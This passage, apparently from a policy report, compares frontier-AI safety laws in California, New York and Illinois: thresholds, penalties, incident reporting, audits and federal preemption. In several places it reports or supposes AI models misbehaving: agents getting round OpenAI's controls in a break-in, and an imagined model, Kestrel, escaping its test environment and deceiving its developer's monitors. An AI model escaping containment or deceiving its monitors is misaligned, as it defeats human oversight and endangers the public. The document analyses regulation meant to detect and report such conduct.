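The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. The model with 200 billion weights in the earlier example would fall under the strictest European duties but reach less than a quarter of the American threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers with less revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses cover only large developers. A start-up that used investors' money to train a very powerful model before it had much revenue would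 face no fine under those clauses for ignoring its duties.

New York's law was originally stricter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

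The table is based on the legal texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
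| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it "in detail" and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Report on each new model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that officials accept | Every three months, or on another schedule, with officials' agreement "as appropriate" |
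| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

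In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York's new office can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so the state's law could become stricter without another vote by the legislature.

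Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's requirement to report on new models begins. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives the date as 2028. The enacted text delays only the framework and the audits, which suggests that the reports begin in 2027. The difference matters little in practice, because the same companies already have to publish such reports under California's law.

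### From promise to duty

The state laws legally require much of what companies promised at Seoul. A company's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The laws also require the company to follow its framework.

SB 53 would probably have settled the dispute over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a company's report is due by the time it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google would have struggled to apply that exemption to a product open to the public.

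The same definition covers limited previews, so OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 was probably due the day it gave the model to a small group of partners in June 2026, before the public launch.

Companies can change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company now deleted the thresholds that its model had just exceeded, as xAI did between its draft and final framework, outsiders would see the change and the stated reason, but the attorney general could not reject the change for being unwise.

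Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What the developer still decides

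According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The developer therefore chooses the tests, thresholds and evaluators, and decides whether to release the model. It must disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing a model, but it could lawfully report no outside involvement if its framework had not promised any.

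This design makes sense because no state has testers as experienced as those at CAISI or UK AISI, and a pass mark written into law in 2025 might already be out of date. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. The drawback is that companies have an incentive to write vague frameworks. New York requires them to describe their frameworks "in detail", which may limit this, depending on how strictly state officials interpret the requirement.

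The penalties are also small. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained $22 million by skipping a $30 million test. A $1 million penalty would not change that decision even if the company were certain to pay it, and it would owe nothing unless its framework had promised the test. New York's original maximum of $30 million for a repeat violation would have changed the decision if the company thought its chance of paying was above about 73%. The state laws probably work mainly through publicity, since customers and investors may care more than the company does about a lawsuit for breaking its own safety rules.

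### Which incidents count

The laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It can be:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

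If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone had been hurt. By then, the service might have had the weights for months.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably fell outside the definition too, although SB 53 was in force. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest match, because OpenAI's agents got round the company's controls, but it also requires deception of the developer and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably dispute both. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found had caused no reported harm, so they would not count either.

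Outsiders cannot easily check how companies apply the definition, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 1, 2027, New York's office from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. The first California totals should show whether companies have reported anything. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

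Employees are another possible source of information. California protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of its law in good faith. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

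### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can ban note-taking.

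This is a stronger right of access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic by invitation, but the auditor's job is narrower. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mostly requires the company to follow its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a clean report by following it. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

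The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company can make the same kinds of redaction in their copy. The attorney general might therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence. Officials can question the auditor, who will have seen that evidence, but the law does not explicitly require the auditor to answer.

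California is trying to ensure that auditors are trustworthy before it requires anyone to hire them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject, according to CIO Dive. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy's *SB 813* contains the enacted text). To qualify, an auditor must show technical expertise and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or let their security lapse.

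The second, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. In the June version that CalMatters summarises, auditors could not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the agency could investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it gives audited companies no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit is relevant but does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for an audit than under Dean Ball's plan for private certifiers. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements.

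Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, but California's agency has until the start of that year to finish its criteria. The first Illinois auditors will therefore probably have no California designation, which Illinois law does not require.

### One imagined release under three laws

Suppose the company behind Kestrel, the imagined model from the European example, releases it in 2028, when all three laws fully apply. Kestrel is now large enough to exceed the American threshold. As before, an early version breaks out of its test environment in one of 400 runs, and the final version does not break out in any of 100 runs.

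| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the states learn |
|---|---|---|
| January | Kestrel is in training | New York and Illinois have the company's ownership and contact details on file; no state has to hear about Kestrel |
| March | The early version breaks out and harms nobody | Nothing, because this is probably not a critical safety incident |
| April | The company sends its quarterly summaries of internal risk | All three might learn of the breakout, if the company assessed it and put it in the summary |
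| May | Twenty trusted partners get Kestrel | All three can read the published report, which describes the 100 clean runs |
| June | Kestrel goes on general sale | Nothing new, unless the company has substantially changed the model |
| July 10 | Staff conclude that Kestrel has deceived the company's monitors during ordinary use, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | New York and Illinois get a report by July 13, and California by July 25 |
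| December | The auditor delivers its report to the company | Illinois gets a redacted copy within 30 days; the other states can read the published version |

Unlike the European officials, the states never run Kestrel themselves. They learn of the March result only if the company includes it in a summary, an employee reports it, or an auditor finds it and the company does not redact it.

If the result came out, the ban on misleading statements would matter, because a report that described 100 clean runs and left out an earlier breakout might mislead readers about the risk. The company could reply that it had changed the model before those runs and believed in good faith that the fault was gone. A court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable after only 100 runs.

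### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would go much further than the state laws. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

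This would divide the work differently from any American law now in force. Developers and outsiders would share the testing, and the government would have a veto well before the release decision. That would matter most for models that never go on sale, such as the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. State laws cover such a model only through the developer's own framework and summaries.

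A power to stop training would be difficult to design because someone would have to decide in advance what makes training too risky to continue. Without a published standard, its use could repeat the dispute over Claude Fable 5 at a stage when outsiders know even less about the model. Published criteria, a written decision and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

David Sacks, who had defended the government's position on Fable 5, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. A compulsory wait could also help whichever company was ahead when it began. Sacks's supporters could also cite Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both backed, according to the Daily Herald.

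One reply is that the heaviest duties in Amodei's plan would fall on the companies training the most powerful models, including Anthropic. Congress could also exempt smaller companies, as the states did with their $500 million revenue threshold. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, so its support extended well beyond AI companies.

This reply deals better with start-ups than with close rivals. A company just behind the leaders would be large enough to face every rule and might have the most to lose from a delay. But that is an argument about how to write the rule, and it does not show that outside testing is unnecessary. Companies' support for a law is weak evidence either way, because a developer might back it to protect its own position, because it thinks the law is right, or because the law requires little more than it already does.

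### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Other federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act, neither of which has become law. OpenAI's blueprint would strengthen CAISI and have federal law preempt, or override, state laws. The Trump administration has also pressed for a single national approach. It issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

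The case for federal preemption is that frontier models are sold nationwide and the federal government has the classified knowledge and the experienced testers. Pozza, Scott and White see the RAISE Act as another distinct state standard, in tension with the administration's wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and point to its 72-hour deadline. California and Illinois accept a similar argument within their own borders, since both stop their cities from regulating how frontier developers manage these risks.

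So far, though, the state laws are fairly similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by the three laws. A company can publish one framework and one report per model for all three, and can meet both incident deadlines by following the shorter one. The burden would grow if more states added audits with conflicting rules.

Supporters of the state laws reply that the federal government has offered nothing to replace them. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, made a similar complaint.

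Whether OpenAI's plan would strengthen oversight depends on what powers CAISI received. If Congress kept CAISI's testing voluntary and cancelled the state laws, companies would lose duties that an attorney general can enforce and could decline the federal tests. If CAISI could demand access and publish its findings, the country would gain a kind of testing that no state can provide. Either way, CAISI would need a much larger budget.

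The state laws already contain a possible compromise. California and New York can let a company follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of their own if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter, although New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole law, but only if that standard also required independent audits. Congress could apply the same principle by overriding a state duty only where federal law imposed an equivalent one. The White House accord of September 2026 would not qualify, because its audits are voluntary and it sets no deadline for reporting incidents.
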